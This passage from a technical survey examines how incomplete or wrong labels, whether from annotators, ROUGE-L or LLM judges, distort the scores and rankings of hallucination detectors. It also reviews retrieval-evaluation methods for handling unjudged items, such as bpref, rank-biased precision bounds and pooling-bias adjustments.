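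Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat (2026), in *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, trained a detector on RAGTruth and ran it on the 2,700 test answers. It flagged 916 answers. The original annotators had marked 740 of these as containing an error and 176 as clean. Three LLM judges then evaluated all 916 before and after repair. Before repair, Qwen-2.5-32B classified 74.4% of the 176 answers annotators had marked clean as hallucinated, Llama-3.1-70B 78.4%, and Gemma-2-27B 97.7%.

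The judges evaluated only the 176 answers labeled clean in RAGTruth that one detector had flagged, not the 1,581 it hadn't flagged. An unusually large share of the flagged answers may contain errors, so these figures don't apply to RAGTruth's clean answers in general.

The judges' verdicts on the other 740 answers help show how reliable their objections are. The rates in the last column follow from the published totals.

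| Judge | Called hallucinated, of 176 marked clean | Called hallucinated, of 740 marked as errors |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 74% | 98% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 78% | 94% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 98% | 99.6% |

Gemma rejects nearly every answer, so its rejection of a particular answer carries almost no information. Its chance-corrected agreement with the original labels is 0.029. Qwen does separate the two groups, with an agreement of 0.317, so its verdicts deserve more attention. But the 74% could come from a judge that wrongly rejects three quarters of sound answers, or from a perfect judge if three quarters of the answers contain overlooked errors.

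The same ambiguity affects the step in which a model checks individual claims before repairing them. The checker's precision against the annotators' spans was 0.40, which Mulakkayala and colleagues give as the reason their system edits 83.5% of the 176 clean answers. But by the count in RAGTruth-Enhance, the original annotators marked only about a third of the bad spans. If that is even roughly right, a checker that was nearly always correct could also have had a precision of 0.40. Mulakkayala and colleagues concede that they can't tell from their data whether the edits removed errors the annotators had missed or damaged sound answers.

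Human review of a sample of the disputed answers would resolve more of them than adding another model judge. RAGTruth-Enhance draws on the same test set, so checking its labels for the 176 answers would be an easy first step, although a model also chose which of those answers its reviewers read.

### Overlooked errors and stricter definitions

When a reviewer marks an error that the original annotators did not, the annotators may have overlooked it, or they may have seen it and judged it acceptable. If they overlooked it, the benchmark wrongly penalised the detectors that flagged it. If they judged it acceptable, the reviewer has built a different benchmark, and the earlier scores were fair under the original rules.

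Some of the spans added to RAGTruth are hard to explain as a change in the annotation rules. An answer that turns 95 passengers into 100 conflicts with its source under any definition, and the original annotators had a category for subtle conflicts. They marked roughly 1,700 spans. If the reviewers were right about the 900 spans added in the numbers-and-logic group, the original annotators caught at most about two thirds of the errors, even if no other additions count as overlooked.

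The largest group is much less clear. Whether "the easiest place to enter" supports "a common route" depends on how loosely an answer may paraphrase. Many of the inferences stated as facts are unclear for the same reason, since most summaries drop some of the hedging in their source. These two groups make up 56% of the added spans. Marking all of them is a defensible standard, and useful for a company that has to trace every claim to a document, but the original annotators may not have used it.

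Reviewers can differ on whether a full name is an error when the source gives only part of it. Peisakhovsky and colleagues count a footballer's first name as an error when the article gives only the surname. Seo and colleagues treat almost the same case, a statement with a full name that the document lacks, as ambiguous and remove such statements from their benchmark. A detector that flags the name therefore gets credit only under Peisakhovsky and colleagues' labels.

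The review procedure also affects how much ambiguity reviewers report. Seo and colleagues had an explicit category for debatable cases and placed 46% of the examples they inspected in it. Yu and colleagues resolved almost all their disagreements through discussion. Their examples may have been easier, but two reviewers who must agree on a label usually will, and the published label doesn't show how close the decision was. Reviewers who want to separate oversights from a change of standard would do better to work from the original guidelines, keep a category for unclear cases, and report additions under the old rules separately from those that depend on new ones.

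Re-annotation can prove that a reference is incomplete, since a few plain contradictions are enough, and it can establish a minimum number of missing errors. If a model chose what people reviewed, however, re-annotation can't show how many errors remain. It also doesn't necessarily produce a fairer ranking, because the new labels favour detectors that resemble that model. For example, two sets of new labels rank GPT-4o mini and GLM-4.7 in opposite orders, even though both sets are almost certainly more complete than the old labels.

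## Labels assigned by automatic metrics and language models

The labels in RAGTruth and the medical datasets began with human annotators, but many detector benchmarks don't use annotators. Instead, researchers have a model answer questions from a dataset with short reference answers, then use a program to label each answer as correct or hallucinated by comparing it with the reference. The detectors usually don't see the reference, and researchers calculate their AUROC against the program's labels.

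Automatic comparison with reference answers produces thousands of labels at little cost, but a reference answer can omit true details that a model includes. One question in Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, asks which city the River Yarra flows through, and the reference is "Melbourne". A model answered that the river flows through Melbourne, the capital of the Australian state of Victoria. A human annotator accepted this answer. GPT-5 mini, told to compare the answer with the reference, labelled it a hallucination but accepted a shortened version without the extra detail.

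A claim missing from a short reference counts as an error, just as a document outside a very shallow pool counts as non-relevant in retrieval. Some correct claims are therefore labeled as errors, so the coverage formulas no longer apply.

### Word overlap and entailment

The most common automatic measure is ROUGE-L, which researchers designed for scoring summaries. It finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both texts, with gaps allowed, and calculates

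ROUGE-L = 2 × length of the shared sequence / (words in the answer + words in the reference)

An answer is labeled "hallucinated" if its score falls below a threshold. Valjakka and colleagues list the rules in several well-known detector papers, where the threshold is 0.3 or 0.5.

With a one-word reference, an answer of n words that contains the right word scores 2/(n + 1). At a threshold of 0.3, every answer of six words or more fails. For example, "The River Yarra flows through Melbourne" scores 0.29 and is labeled a hallucination. With a longer reference, a wrong answer can pass. If the reference is "Yes, you can teach an old dog new tricks", the answer "No, you cannot teach an old dog new tricks" shares seven of its nine words and scores 0.78.

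An entailment model is a more sophisticated choice. It estimates whether one text implies another, so it can recognise a paraphrase. But "Melbourne" doesn't imply anything about Victoria, and a strict entailment rule rejects the longer answer too. An LLM judge is more flexible because its prompt can state what counts as an error. Farquhar and colleagues, for example, asked GPT-4 whether a sentence-length answer meant the same as the expected one. (For their longer biographies, they labelled the individual claims by hand.)

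### Two criteria for the same label

Valjakka and colleagues write faithfulness and factual correctness as formulas. Let R be the reference answers and c any claim in the answer. R ⊨ c means that the reference supports c, and R ⊨ ¬c means that it contradicts c. An answer is hallucinated

- under reference faithfulness, if it contains some c for which R ⊨ c does not hold;
- under factual correctness, if it contains some c for which R ⊨ ¬c, or some c that is a specific, checkable detail and is false.

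If the question asks for France's capital and the reference is "Paris", both standards accept "Paris" and reject "Lyon". Both also reject "Paris, founded in 1887", since the date is false as well as absent from the reference. They differ only when the answer adds a true detail that is absent from the reference, which faithfulness rejects and factual correctness accepts. Faithfulness suits a summary but is an odd standard for a trivia question, and most people who read that a detector finds hallucinations in trivia answers will assume the standard is factual correctness.

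To see which standard the automatic labels follow in practice, Valjakka and colleagues drew 300 questions from three datasets and collected answers from three small models, Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B. One annotator labelled all 900 answers for factual correctness, looking up claims that the reference didn't settle, and found 401 hallucinated and 499 correct. A second annotator independently labelled 300 of the 900 and agreed with the first on 90.3%, with a kappa of 0.81.

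Seven LLM judges then labelled the same answers under different prompts. The reference prompt defined a hallucination as any claim the reference did not support, and prohibited the use of outside knowledge. The factual prompt allowed details missing from the reference if they were true. In the table, kappa is the average over the three answering models, and the counts are totals.

| Judge | Kappa with the annotator, reference prompt | Kappa, factual prompt | Correct answers labelled hallucinated (of 499), reference → factual | Hallucinated answers labelled correct (of 401), reference → factual |
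|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.19 | 0.72 | 381 → 76 | 4 → 47 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.41 | 0.72 | 255 → 58 | 15 → 66 |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.51 | 0.65 | 172 → 65 | 50 → 90 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 84 → 54 | 43 → 58 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.47 | 0.57 | 181 → 51 | 61 → 136 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.30 | 0.51 | 278 → 95 | 48 → 122 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.29 | 0.33 | 216 → 26 | 108 → 260 |

Under the reference prompt, GPT-5.4 rejected 144 of Mistral's 147 correct answers. It was following the prompt, so the rejections are hard to attribute to a lack of ability. Claude Opus 4.7 agreed much better with the annotator under the same prompt, perhaps because it applied the instruction less literally. Valjakka and colleagues leave the cause open, but in either case a more capable judge does not correct a prompt that specifies the wrong criterion.

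A further experiment with GPT-5 mini rules out the possibility that the improvement came from the factual prompt's clearer structure, since that prompt was also longer and had a decision tree. A short version of the factual prompt had a kappa of 0.71, nearly the same as the long version's 0.74 in that run. When the reference prompt was given a decision tree, its kappa fell from 0.41 to 0.31.

Another experiment tested whether the added details caused the false labels, using 140 answers that both annotators had accepted. A language model deleted everything except the direct answer to the question, without changing the words it kept. People checked the results and discarded two. The average length fell from 48 words to 16. Under the reference prompt, GPT-5 mini had labelled 73 of the remaining 138 original answers as hallucinated, but only 32 of the shortened versions. Elaboration therefore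 accounts for more than half of these false labels. The rest must have some other cause, since they occurred even without the added details.

GPT-5 mini missed more hallucinated answers with the factual prompt than with the reference prompt (66 compared with 15). A reference answer of "Melbourne" can't help a judge decide whether a date later in the answer is right, so the judge has to rely on its own knowledge. The hallucinations it misses go unlabeled, as do those that human annotators miss.

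A realistic hallucination rate is poor evidence that the individual labels are right. With the factual prompt, GPT-5 mini labelled 393 of the 900 answers as hallucinated, close to the annotator's 401. But it wrongly labelled 58 answers as hallucinated and missed 66 that the annotator had labelled, and these errors nearly cancelled out.

The metrics did worse than most of the judges. The entailment model rejected 468 of the 499 correct answers. ROUGE-L more often made the opposite error, accepting hallucinated answers, but only because Valjakka and colleagues chose its threshold to match the human labels. The best thresholds were between 0.03 and 0.07, far below those in the published rules. Even with thresholds chosen this way, ROUGE-L accepted 195 of the 401 hallucinated answers in tests on held-out data.

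### What wrong labels do to AUROC

Suppose a share b of the answers labelled hallucinated are really correct, and a share a of those labelled correct are really hallucinated. If the mistakes are unrelated to a detector's scores, the formula for missing labels becomes

observed AUROC − 0.5 = (1 − a − b) × (true AUROC − 0.5)

For GPT-5 mini with the reference prompt, a is 15/259, or 0.06, and b is 255/641, or 0.40. A detector with a true AUROC of 0.80 would score 0.66. With the factual prompt, a is 0.13 and b is 0.15, and the same detector would score 0.72.

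These mistakes fall on answers that say more than they need to, so they can put the detectors in the wrong order, which random mistakes would not do. With the factual prompt, the three judges that agreed best with the annotator disagreed on 4–5% of answers of up to 32 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), but on 18–19% of complete answers of 96 tokens or more. A detector that gives long answers high scores will get credit for many of the false labels. This is the length effect that Santilli and colleagues warned about.

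### When ROUGE labels give way to a judge

Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Progress*, measured how much the choice of labels affects the measured performance of published methods. They had Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B answer questions from three datasets, and labelled the answers once with ROUGE-L, at a threshold of 0.3, and once with GPT-4o mini as a judge. Then they scored six detectors against each set of labels. Perplexity measures how low a probability the model assigned to its own words. Semantic entropy is the method of Farquhar and colleagues, and length-normalised entropy is an older, related method that ignores meaning. Eigenscore, eRank and LogDet are statistics of the model's internal activations. The table gives the average AUROC over the three datasets.

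| Detector | Llama, ROUGE labels | Llama, judge labels | Mistral, ROUGE labels | Mistral, judge labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.751 | 0.760 | 0.782 | 0.712 |
| Eigenscore | 0.763 | 0.686 | 0.817 | 0.656 |
| eRank | 0.765 | 0.638 | 0.765 | 0.611 |
| Perplexity | 0.715 | 0.725 | 0.737 | 0.570 |
| Length-normalised entropy | 0.547 | 0.617 | 0.679 | 0.633 |
| LogDet | 0.545 | 0.520 | 0.678 | 0.544 |

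The largest single drop was in perplexity's score on Mistral's answers to one dataset, which fell from 0.852 to 0.584. Janiak and colleagues report this as a 45.9% drop because they divide the difference by the lower score; dividing by the original score gives 31%. Guessing scores 0.5 on this measure, so neither percentage is ideal. Measured from 0.5, perplexity lost about three quarters of its apparent advantage.

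On the Llama answers, three of the six detectors had slightly or clearly higher averages with the judge's labels than with ROUGE's, which contradicts the paper's conclusion that performance drops steeply across all methods. More important, the ranking changed. On Llama, eRank fell from first place to fourth, and semantic entropy rose from third to first. Across detectors and datasets, the Mistral scores under the two kinds of label had a correlation of only 0.55, so a researcher who chose a method by its ROUGE results could easily have chosen badly.

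Three people labelled 200 of Mistral's answers, and they agreed with 74% of the judge's hallucination labels and 40% of ROUGE's. Each method found 96% of the hallucinations. The sample deliberately included many answers on which the two methods disagreed, so these percentages don't describe ordinary answers, and they come from one model on one dataset. They do support ranking the judge above ROUGE. They are also consistent with how ROUGE is calculated. When the reference is one word, long answers get low scores, so ROUGE should reject many correct answers for their length.

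Janiak and colleagues observed the same pattern directly, with answers of more than 100 tokens consistently scoring below the threshold whether or not they were right. In another test, they duplicated sentences in Mistral's answers, which adds neither information nor errors. With four repetitions, AUROC on one dataset rose from 0.852 to 0.964.

Some detectors' scores also depend strongly on length. On Mistral's answers, length had a correlation of 0.89 with Eigenscore and 0.80 with eRank, and the measured performance of both detectors dropped sharply when the labels changed. Perplexity, however, lost nothing on average on Llama's answers, despite a correlation of 0.84 with length. When the models first saw five examples of the expected answer format, the two kinds of label gave closer results for most detectors, because ROUGE is less likely to misjudge answers that follow the format of the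 reference. Eigenscore's average loss on Llama, for example, shrank from 0.077 to 0.014.

Length can even serve as a detector. Janiak and colleagues used the average length of several sampled answers as a hallucination score. With the five examples in the prompt, this score had an average AUROC of 0.713 against the judge's labels on Mistral. Only semantic entropy, at 0.732, did better among the five established detectors in that comparison. On Llama, the length score had an AUROC of 0.721 and beat only eRank.

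They take this to mean that hallucinated answers are longer, and their judge's labels do show that pattern. The models may well ramble when they don't know the answer, but part of the pattern could come from the judge, if GPT-4o mini also tends to reject long answers. The labels alone can't separate these explanations. Fujikawa and Sato (2026), in *Max-pooling Network Revisited*, used a different kind of text, a dataset of long answers, typically over 700 tokens, in which a language model had checked the named entities by web search. There the length signal nearly vanished, with an AUROC of at most 0.59 for length alone.

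### Detectors that share the labeller's mistakes

Eigenscore's agreement with ROUGE is accidental, since nobody designed the detector to imitate the metric. When one LLM judge labels the benchmark and another is evaluated on it, the two are likely to agree much more closely, because they may have similar training and make the same factual errors.

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 answers, 200 are hallucinated. A judge labels 200 answers as hallucinated, but only 160 of them are, so it misses 40 hallucinated answers and wrongly labels 40 others. Two detectors each flag 200 answers, 150 of which are hallucinated, so both have a true precision, recall and F1 of 0.75.

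The first detector's mistakes are independent of the judge's. About 120 of its 150 correct flags match a label, as do two or three of its 50 false alarms, for an F1 of about 0.61. The second detector makes many of the same mistakes as the judge. It misses the 40 hallucinations that the judge missed, along with ten others, and its false alarms include the 40 answers that the judge wrongly marked. As a result, 190 of its 200 flags match a label, and its F1 is 0.95, higher than the 0.80 that a perfect detector would get.

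Wrong labels are worse in one respect than a biased pool, which can only lower a new system's score. Wrong labels can also raise a detector's measured precision above its true value, so a new detector can outscore others by repeating the labeller's mistakes.

In information retrieval, LLM relevance judges read a query and a document and label the document as relevant or not. Balog, Metzler and Qin (2025), in *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants*, found that these judges significantly favoured search systems that use a language model to rank documents, and had trouble telling apart systems of similar quality.

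In *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models* (2024), Upadhyay, Pradeep and colleagues compared automatic and human judgments for 77 runs from 19 teams at TREC. They found that the two sets of judgments ranked the runs in much the same order, and concluded that automatic judgments could replace human ones for comparing runs. Clarke and Dietz disagreed in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment* (2024). They had entered a run designed to exploit the automatic judge, and it received an artificially high score.

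These findings are easier to reconcile than the titles suggest. A rank correlation over dozens of runs can stay high while one unusual run is badly misplaced, as the arithmetic for the NeuCLIR collections showed. Someone who wants to know whether search systems in general have improved may be content with that. Someone deciding whether a particular LLM-based system is the best has to worry about exactly the case that the correlation barely registers. (Some researchers use language models only to fill gaps in human judgments, which limits the exposure.)

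Language models that judge hallucinations may make some of the same mistakes. In the study by Valjakka and colleagues, the commercial judges with factual prompts had an average kappa of 0.78 with each other, but their kappas with the human annotator were mostly between 0.6 and 0.78. If their mistakes were independent, they should agree with each other less than with the truth. The comparison is rough because the average seems to include GPT-5 mini under two similar prompts, and the annotator made mistakes too.

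The same data give little sign that judges are more lenient toward answers they wrote themselves. With the factual prompt, Gemma-2-9B missed 33% of its own hallucinated answers, compared with 28% of Llama's and 40% of Mistral's. Two of the judges had also written answers, but Valjakka and colleagues don't treat these cases as evidence for or against such leniency.

### Relabelling with a second judge

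Researchers can check how much a result depends on one judge by using a second judge from a different company. Fujikawa and Sato did this for a detector that reads a model's internal activations at every token and keeps the highest value of each learned feature (max pooling). GPT-5 mini had labelled the answers they used to train and test this detector and six others. The detectors could therefore have learned GPT-5 mini's labelling quirks instead of how to recognise errors, which would raise their scores on a test labelled by the same judge.

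They drew 300 test answers for each of 12 model-dataset combinations (3,600 in total) and had Claude Sonnet 5.5 label them by the same criterion. They did not retrain the detectors. The two judges agreed on 94.1% of the answers. Sonnet then checked 2,013 answers again with a web search, including all those the judges had disagreed on.

| Detector | AUROC, GPT-5 mini labels | Sonnet labels | Sonnet labels with web search |
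|---|---|---|---|
| Max pooling | 0.897 | 0.879 | 0.883 |
| HaMI with semantic weighting | 0.892 | 0.877 | 0.876 |
| Mean pooling | 0.882 | 0.869 | 0.870 |
| HaMI | 0.867 | 0.852 | 0.853 |
| Last-token probe | 0.858 | 0.841 | 0.842 |
| SAPLMA | 0.857 | 0.840 | 0.843 |
| Semantic entropy probe | 0.811 | 0.787 | 0.787 |

Every detector scored 0.013 to 0.024 lower with the first set of Sonnet labels, and the order of all seven stayed the same. With the web search, two detectors that had been 0.001 apart switched places. This effect is far smaller than that of replacing ROUGE.

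If GPT-5 mini's mistakes were random and Sonnet's labels were more accurate, the detectors' scores should have risen under Sonnet's labels. They fell, so either the detectors had learned some of GPT-5 mini's tendencies or Sonnet's labels were less accurate. The first explanation is somewhat more likely, because web search should have improved Sonnet's labels but recovered little of the loss. However, much of the loss came from one biomedical dataset, where Sonnet was more lenient about partly correct lists. Every detector lost between 0.04 and 0.06 on that dataset, while no detector lost more than 0.014 on average across the others. Although both judges had the same instructions, they evidently used different criteria for partly correct lists.

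The methods ranked in the same order under all three sets of labels, which supports the large differences between them. The semantic entropy probe was last by a wide margin each time. First place is less certain. Max pooling led semantically weighted HaMI by only 0.005, 0.002 and 0.007, differences too small for any choice of judge to settle. In the full test data, its advantage was statistically clear in only three of the 12 settings, and it was clearly behind in one.

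The test also has two limitations. First, both judges saw the same reference answers and applied the same criterion, so mistakes caused by the reference or by a widespread false belief would appear in both sets of labels. Second, none of the seven detectors was itself an LLM judge, so the test doesn't show how a GPT-5 mini judge would have fared against GPT-5 mini's own labels. The closest was HaMI with semantic weighting, which uses GPT-4o mini to decide whether sampled answers agree. It lost 0.015 when the labels came from another company's model, no more than most of the others, so there is no sign here that sharing a developer with the labeller helped.

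Fujikawa and Sato compared their judge, GPT-5 mini, with human labels from TruthfulQA, a dataset of questions that invite common misconceptions. The judge agreed with 95.3% of the labels. It missed only four of 873 wrong answers and rejected 83 of 980 correct ones, typically because they were hedged or incomplete. But these figures exclude 147 of the original 2,000 samples, because the procedure discarded any answer that the judge first called hallucinated and then found factual when checking it against its own knowledge. In the main experiments, this step removed between 2.6% and 24.7% of the answers, depending on the model and dataset. It keeps some false error labels out of the benchmark, but it also removes many of the doubtful cases, on which judges, and probably detectors, would differ most.

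### When automatic labels are enough

A judge's labels are good enough to rank detectors if its mistakes are mostly unrelated to the features of answers that the detectors respond to, and if the detectors differ enough in performance. An overall agreement rate doesn't show whether either condition holds. For example, a judge that agrees with people on 95% of answers could make all its mistakes on the longest 10%, which would favor a detector whose scores depend on answer length.

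The criterion needs checking first, because a second judge with the same prompt will repeat any misunderstanding of it. Valjakka and colleagues recommend validating the labels on a small set labelled by people, who must apply the criterion the benchmark is meant to measure. Annotators who all compare answers strictly with the reference could agree perfectly and still reject the answer about Melbourne and Victoria. The sample should also cover the range of answers in the benchmark, since a judge that does well on one-line trivia answers may not do well on paragraphs.

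It helps to compare the judge's mistakes across short and long answers, or across any other property the detectors might be picking up, and to include answer length as a baseline detector. If a complicated method can't beat that baseline, the labels or the method should be examined more closely.

A second judge is most useful for finding the answers that people should read. GPT-5 mini and Sonnet disagreed on about 210 of 3,600 answers, which a few people could review in days. The reviewers would also need a random sample of the answers on which the judges agreed, to catch the mistakes that both judges made. The same sample could be used to statistically correct the judge's error rate.

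Automatic labels are a poor basis for choosing between detectors whose AUROCs differ by one or two hundredths. They are also unsuitable as the only reference when one of the detectors is an LLM judge, particularly one related to the labeller. TRIVIA+ has a better design for detectors that learn from labels. It uses corrupted labels only for training and human-verified labels for testing, so a detector that has learned a labeller's mistakes scores lower when it repeats them.

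## Scoring with unjudged items and predicting their labels

When a new detector flags items that nobody has judged, the evaluator doesn't have to count those flags as false alarms. Retrieval researchers have developed several alternatives, most of which need no new human judgments. Detector B from the hypothetical benchmark of 1,000 items shows how much the choice matters. Of its 144 flags, 76 are on judged items, 72 of which are errors. The other 68 are on unjudged items, 48 of which are errors, though the evaluator can't know that.

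| Treatment of the 68 unjudged flags | Precision of B |
|---|---|
| Count them all as wrong | 72/144 = 0.50 |
| Ignore them | 72/76 = 0.95 |
| Count them all as right | 140/144 = 0.97 |
| True labels | 120/144 = 0.83 |

All the experiments in this section used search results. The methods are untested on hallucination labels, and the figures for A and B come only from arithmetic.

The methods also require a record of which items have been judged, so evaluators have to decide what counts as a judgment. In MDHJudgments, more than half of the sections, 907 in all, were read by annotators but never went to an adjudicator. These sections are unjudged if only adjudication counts, but if an annotator's reading is enough, the dataset has no unjudged sections and the methods don't apply.

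### Ignoring unjudged items

The best-known measure that ignores unjudged documents is bpref, short for binary preference, which Buckley and Voorhees (2004), in *Retrieval Evaluation with Incomplete Information*, introduced. It checks how often a system ranks judged relevant documents above judged non-relevant ones. For a topic with R known relevant documents,

bpref = (1/R) × Σ (1 − n(r)/R)

where the sum runs over the relevant documents r that the system retrieved, and n(r) is the number of judged non-relevant documents ranked above r. Only the first R non-relevant documents count, so no term falls below zero.

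Suppose R is 4 and a system returns seven documents in this order: relevant, unjudged, non-relevant, relevant, unjudged, unjudged, relevant. It never finds the fourth relevant document. The first relevant document has no non-relevant document above it, so it contributes 1. The other two each have one above them, so they contribute 0.75 each. Bpref is (1 + 0.75 + 0.75)/4, or 0.625. Average precision, with unjudged documents counted as non-relevant, is (1 + 2/4 + 3/7)/4, or 0.48. If the system put three more unjudged documents at the top of its list, average precision would drop to 0.21 and bpref would stay at 0.625.

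Bpref requires a ranking, so it suits detectors that give scores. It is similar to AUROC, which counts the same kind of pairs but uses every non-relevant item instead of the R highest. An evaluator could get much the same effect by calculating AUROC on the judged items alone. For a yes-or-no detector, the equivalent is precision among the judged flags, which is the 0.95 in the table.

To test the measure, Buckley and Voorhees took the runs from three TREC tasks and threw away more and more of the judgments. For each topic, they shuffled the relevant documents and the judged non-relevant ones separately, then kept the first 90% of each list, then 80%, and so on down to 1%. They ranked the runs with each of the 16 reduced sets and compared the result with the ranking from the full set. (They used a variant, bpref-10, which adds 10 to the R inside the sum and counts ten more non-relevant documents,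 because the plain version is too coarse for a topic with only one or two relevant documents.)

In this study, two rankings count as equivalent if Kendall's tau is above 0.9. Tau for bpref-10 stayed above 0.9 until about half of the judgments were removed on the noisiest collection, and about three quarters on TREC-8. The rankings from MAP changed sooner. The smallest judgment sets show little about any measure, because when only 1% of the judgments remained, 78% to 92% of the topics had a single relevant document left.

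This is good evidence for bpref when judgments are missing at random, but not when the pool is biased, because each reduced set was a random sample of the full one. Buckley and Voorhees explicitly assume that the judgments are "fair, though incomplete". More exactly, bpref is valid if, for a given system and rank, a relevant document is as likely to be in the pool as a non-relevant one. They warn that a good system with a new approach might violate this condition by retrieving non-relevant documents of a kind that no pooled system returns. They support bpref by noting that only 70 of the 124 TREC-8 runs contributed to the pool, yet bpref and MAP agreed strongly on all 124. But TREC-8 is one of the most complete collections, and the runs that didn't contribute came from the same year as those that did.

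A pool of detector flags violates the assumption almost by design. Reviewers had judged 72 of B's 120 correct flags, or 60%, but only 4 of its 24 false alarms, or 17%. The precision among judged flags is

true precision × (share of correct flags judged / share of all flags judged)

which for B is 0.833 × 0.60/0.53, or 0.95. Had reviewers judged 60% of the false alarms as well, the result would have been exactly right.

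This kind of imbalance is probably common. Two good detectors will often flag the same real errors, but their false alarms tend to differ. The pool then contains many of a new detector's successes and few of its failures, so ignoring the unjudged items inflates its score. The reverse could happen with LLM judges that share a misconception, because a judge that contributed to the pool would have added the false alarms they have in common.

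*On the Robustness of Information Retrieval Metrics to Biased Relevance Assessments* (Sakai, 2009) compares nine measures as the number of systems in the pool and the depth of the pool are reduced, a test that bpref had lacked. Some of the measures use a condensed list, which is the ranking with unjudged documents removed. In the seven-document example, the condensed list is relevant, non-relevant, relevant, relevant, and its average precision is 0.60. Earlier studies, which sampled judgments at random, had favoured condensed lists. With biased judgments, measures that use condensed lists were not necessarily better than ordinary measures, which count unjudged documents as non-relevant.

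Average precision on the condensed list generally beat bpref despite the bias. A likely reason is that bpref divides every penalty by R. On a topic with 100 relevant documents, a non-relevant document in first place reduces the credit for a relevant document in second place by only 1% under bpref, but by half under average precision.

Ignoring the unjudged items also doesn't correct recall. A's recall is still 0.833 on these labels because its output helped determine which items were labeled, and its F1 is still higher than B's, at 0.833 against 0.735.

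### Reporting a range

An evaluator who doesn't want to guess can give the lowest and highest scores that the unjudged items allow. Rank-biased precision (RBP), a measure that Alistair Moffat and Justin Zobel proposed, makes this easy. It imagines a user who reads down a ranking and goes on from each document to the next with probability p. Park, in *Uncertainty in Rank-Biased Precision*, gives the formula as

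RBP = (1 − p) × Σ rᵢ pⁱ⁻¹

where rᵢ is 1 if the document at rank i is relevant and 0 if not. An unjudged document at rank i could add anything from nothing to (1 − p)pⁱ⁻¹. The total of these possible additions is the residual. With p = 0.8, the seven-document list scores 0.35 if its three unjudged documents are all non-relevant. The residual is 0.31, so the score is 0.66 if they are all relevant. MAP has no equally simple residual, because each new relevant document also changes the total that the system should have found.

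The residual can be large even for a well-judged run. If assessors have judged the top ten documents and none of the next 90, it is 0.107 for p = 0.8. Park narrows the range by assuming that every unjudged document has the same probability q of being relevant. The expected addition to the score is then q times the residual, and chance variation mostly averages out over many queries. With q = 0.2 and 50 queries, the run in this example gains about 0.021, give or take 0.004, rather than anywhere from 0 to 0.107. Park also simulated systems that rank relevant documents first. This left fewer relevant documents at the unjudged ranks, and both the addition and its spread shrank.

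But that precision depends on knowing q, which the pool does not provide for a novel system. Park acknowledges that more work is needed to determine such values in practice.

Ordinary precision can be bounded in the same way as RBP, but without a ranking, because each unjudged flag adds either 1/|D| or nothing. If the existing judgments are right, B's precision must lie between 0.50 and 0.97. It equals 0.50 + 0.47q, where q is the fraction of unjudged flags that are real errors. Ignoring the unjudged flags assumes that q is 0.95, the rate among the judged ones. If the unjudged flags are instead assumed to be no better than items picked at random, 20% of which are errors, B's precision is 0.59. The true q is 48/68, or 0.71.

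The bounds on recall are nearly useless, because any of the 792 unjudged items that B did not flag could also be an error. B's recall could be anywhere from 0.08 to 0.74, and A's from 0.10 to 0.83.

A break-even point is more informative. B overtakes A on F1 if at least 37 of its 68 unjudged flags, a little over half, are real errors, however many errors remain among the other unjudged items. It is much easier for an evaluator to form an opinion on whether that many flags are right than on B's true score. The break-even point also shows whether paying for more judgments could change the outcome.

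### Adjusting the score for the expected loss

Another approach is to estimate how much a system's score drops when it is left out of the pool, and add that amount back. The leave-out-uniques test is an obvious way to estimate this. If the pooled systems' scores drop by 3% on average when they are left out, the evaluator could raise a new system's score to compensate.

This is risky because an average correction works for systems like those already in the pool, which need it least. In the AQUAINT collection, the average loss was 3.2%, but the Sabir run would have dropped from 0.266 to 0.202. Correcting 0.202 for the average loss gives 0.209, which restores about a tenth of what the run would have lost.

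*The Solitude of Relevant Documents in the Pool* (2016) reports that, in pools of fixed depth, the probability of contributing new relevant documents followed a log-normal distribution across runs, so most runs contribute few and a small number contribute many. An estimator that corrects precision at a fixed rank uses this distribution as its starting point. Across 15 test collections, it came closer than earlier estimators to the scores from the original pools.

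Other corrections also measure how the new run affects the pooled ones. *The Curious Incidence of Bias Corrections in the Pool* (Lipani, Lupu and Hanbury, 2016) compared several of them under different pooling strategies on 12 TREC collections. *Can Deep Effectiveness Metrics Be Evaluated Using Shallow Judgment Pools?* (Lu, Moffat and Culpepper, 2017) studied adjustments for measures that count results far down a ranking when assessors have judged only the top. These methods rely on ranks and pool depth, so they would need to be adapted for a yes-or-no detector.

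A further difficulty is that few detectors contribute to hallucination benchmarks. In the example, the only contributors are A and the annotators. Without its own contribution, A would have labels for only the 20 errors that the annotators also found, and its precision would fall from 0.83 to 0.17. The annotators' precision would fall from 1 to 0.50. The average loss is 0.58, and adding it to B's 0.50 gives an impossible precision of 1.08. The estimate is too high because removing one of two contributors leaves a much smaller pool than the one used to score B.

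Webber and Park (2009), in *Score adjustment for correction of pooling bias*, call the assumption that a new system resembles the existing ones "problematic". They propose that assessors fully judge the results of every system, new and old, on a common set of topics. The evaluator measures how much the new system's score drops on these topics when its own contribution to the judgments is left out, then adjusts its scores on the other topics by that amount. In resampling experiments on TREC data, this adjustment markedly reduced the error even with relatively few common topics, and more topics reduced it further.

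The method requires some new judging, but it also works for yes-or-no detectors, with chatbot responses in place of topics. If reviewers checked all of B's flags in a random tenth of the benchmark, they would have about seven unjudged flags to read. On average, they would find that a third of B's flags there were unlabeled errors, which is the right correction. But with about 14 flags in the sample, the estimate would typically be off by about 0.12. The sample also must not favor easy or interesting responses.

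### Predicting the missing labels

Unlike the methods so far, a classifier uses the content of unjudged items. Buttcher and colleagues (2007) trained one on the existing judgments and used it to predict labels for the remaining documents, aiming to turn a biased set of judgments into an unbiased one. Their evaluations were more accurate than bpref's, especially when the pool held many judged documents but was highly biased against some systems.

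Bpref performs worst in that situation, so the result is encouraging. However, the classifier may learn misleading features. If nearly all the known relevant documents contain the title words, a classifier could treat those words as a sign of relevance and reject the relevant documents that the pool missed. Similarly, a hallucination classifier trained on labelled errors could learn to detect obvious errors and miss subtle ones.

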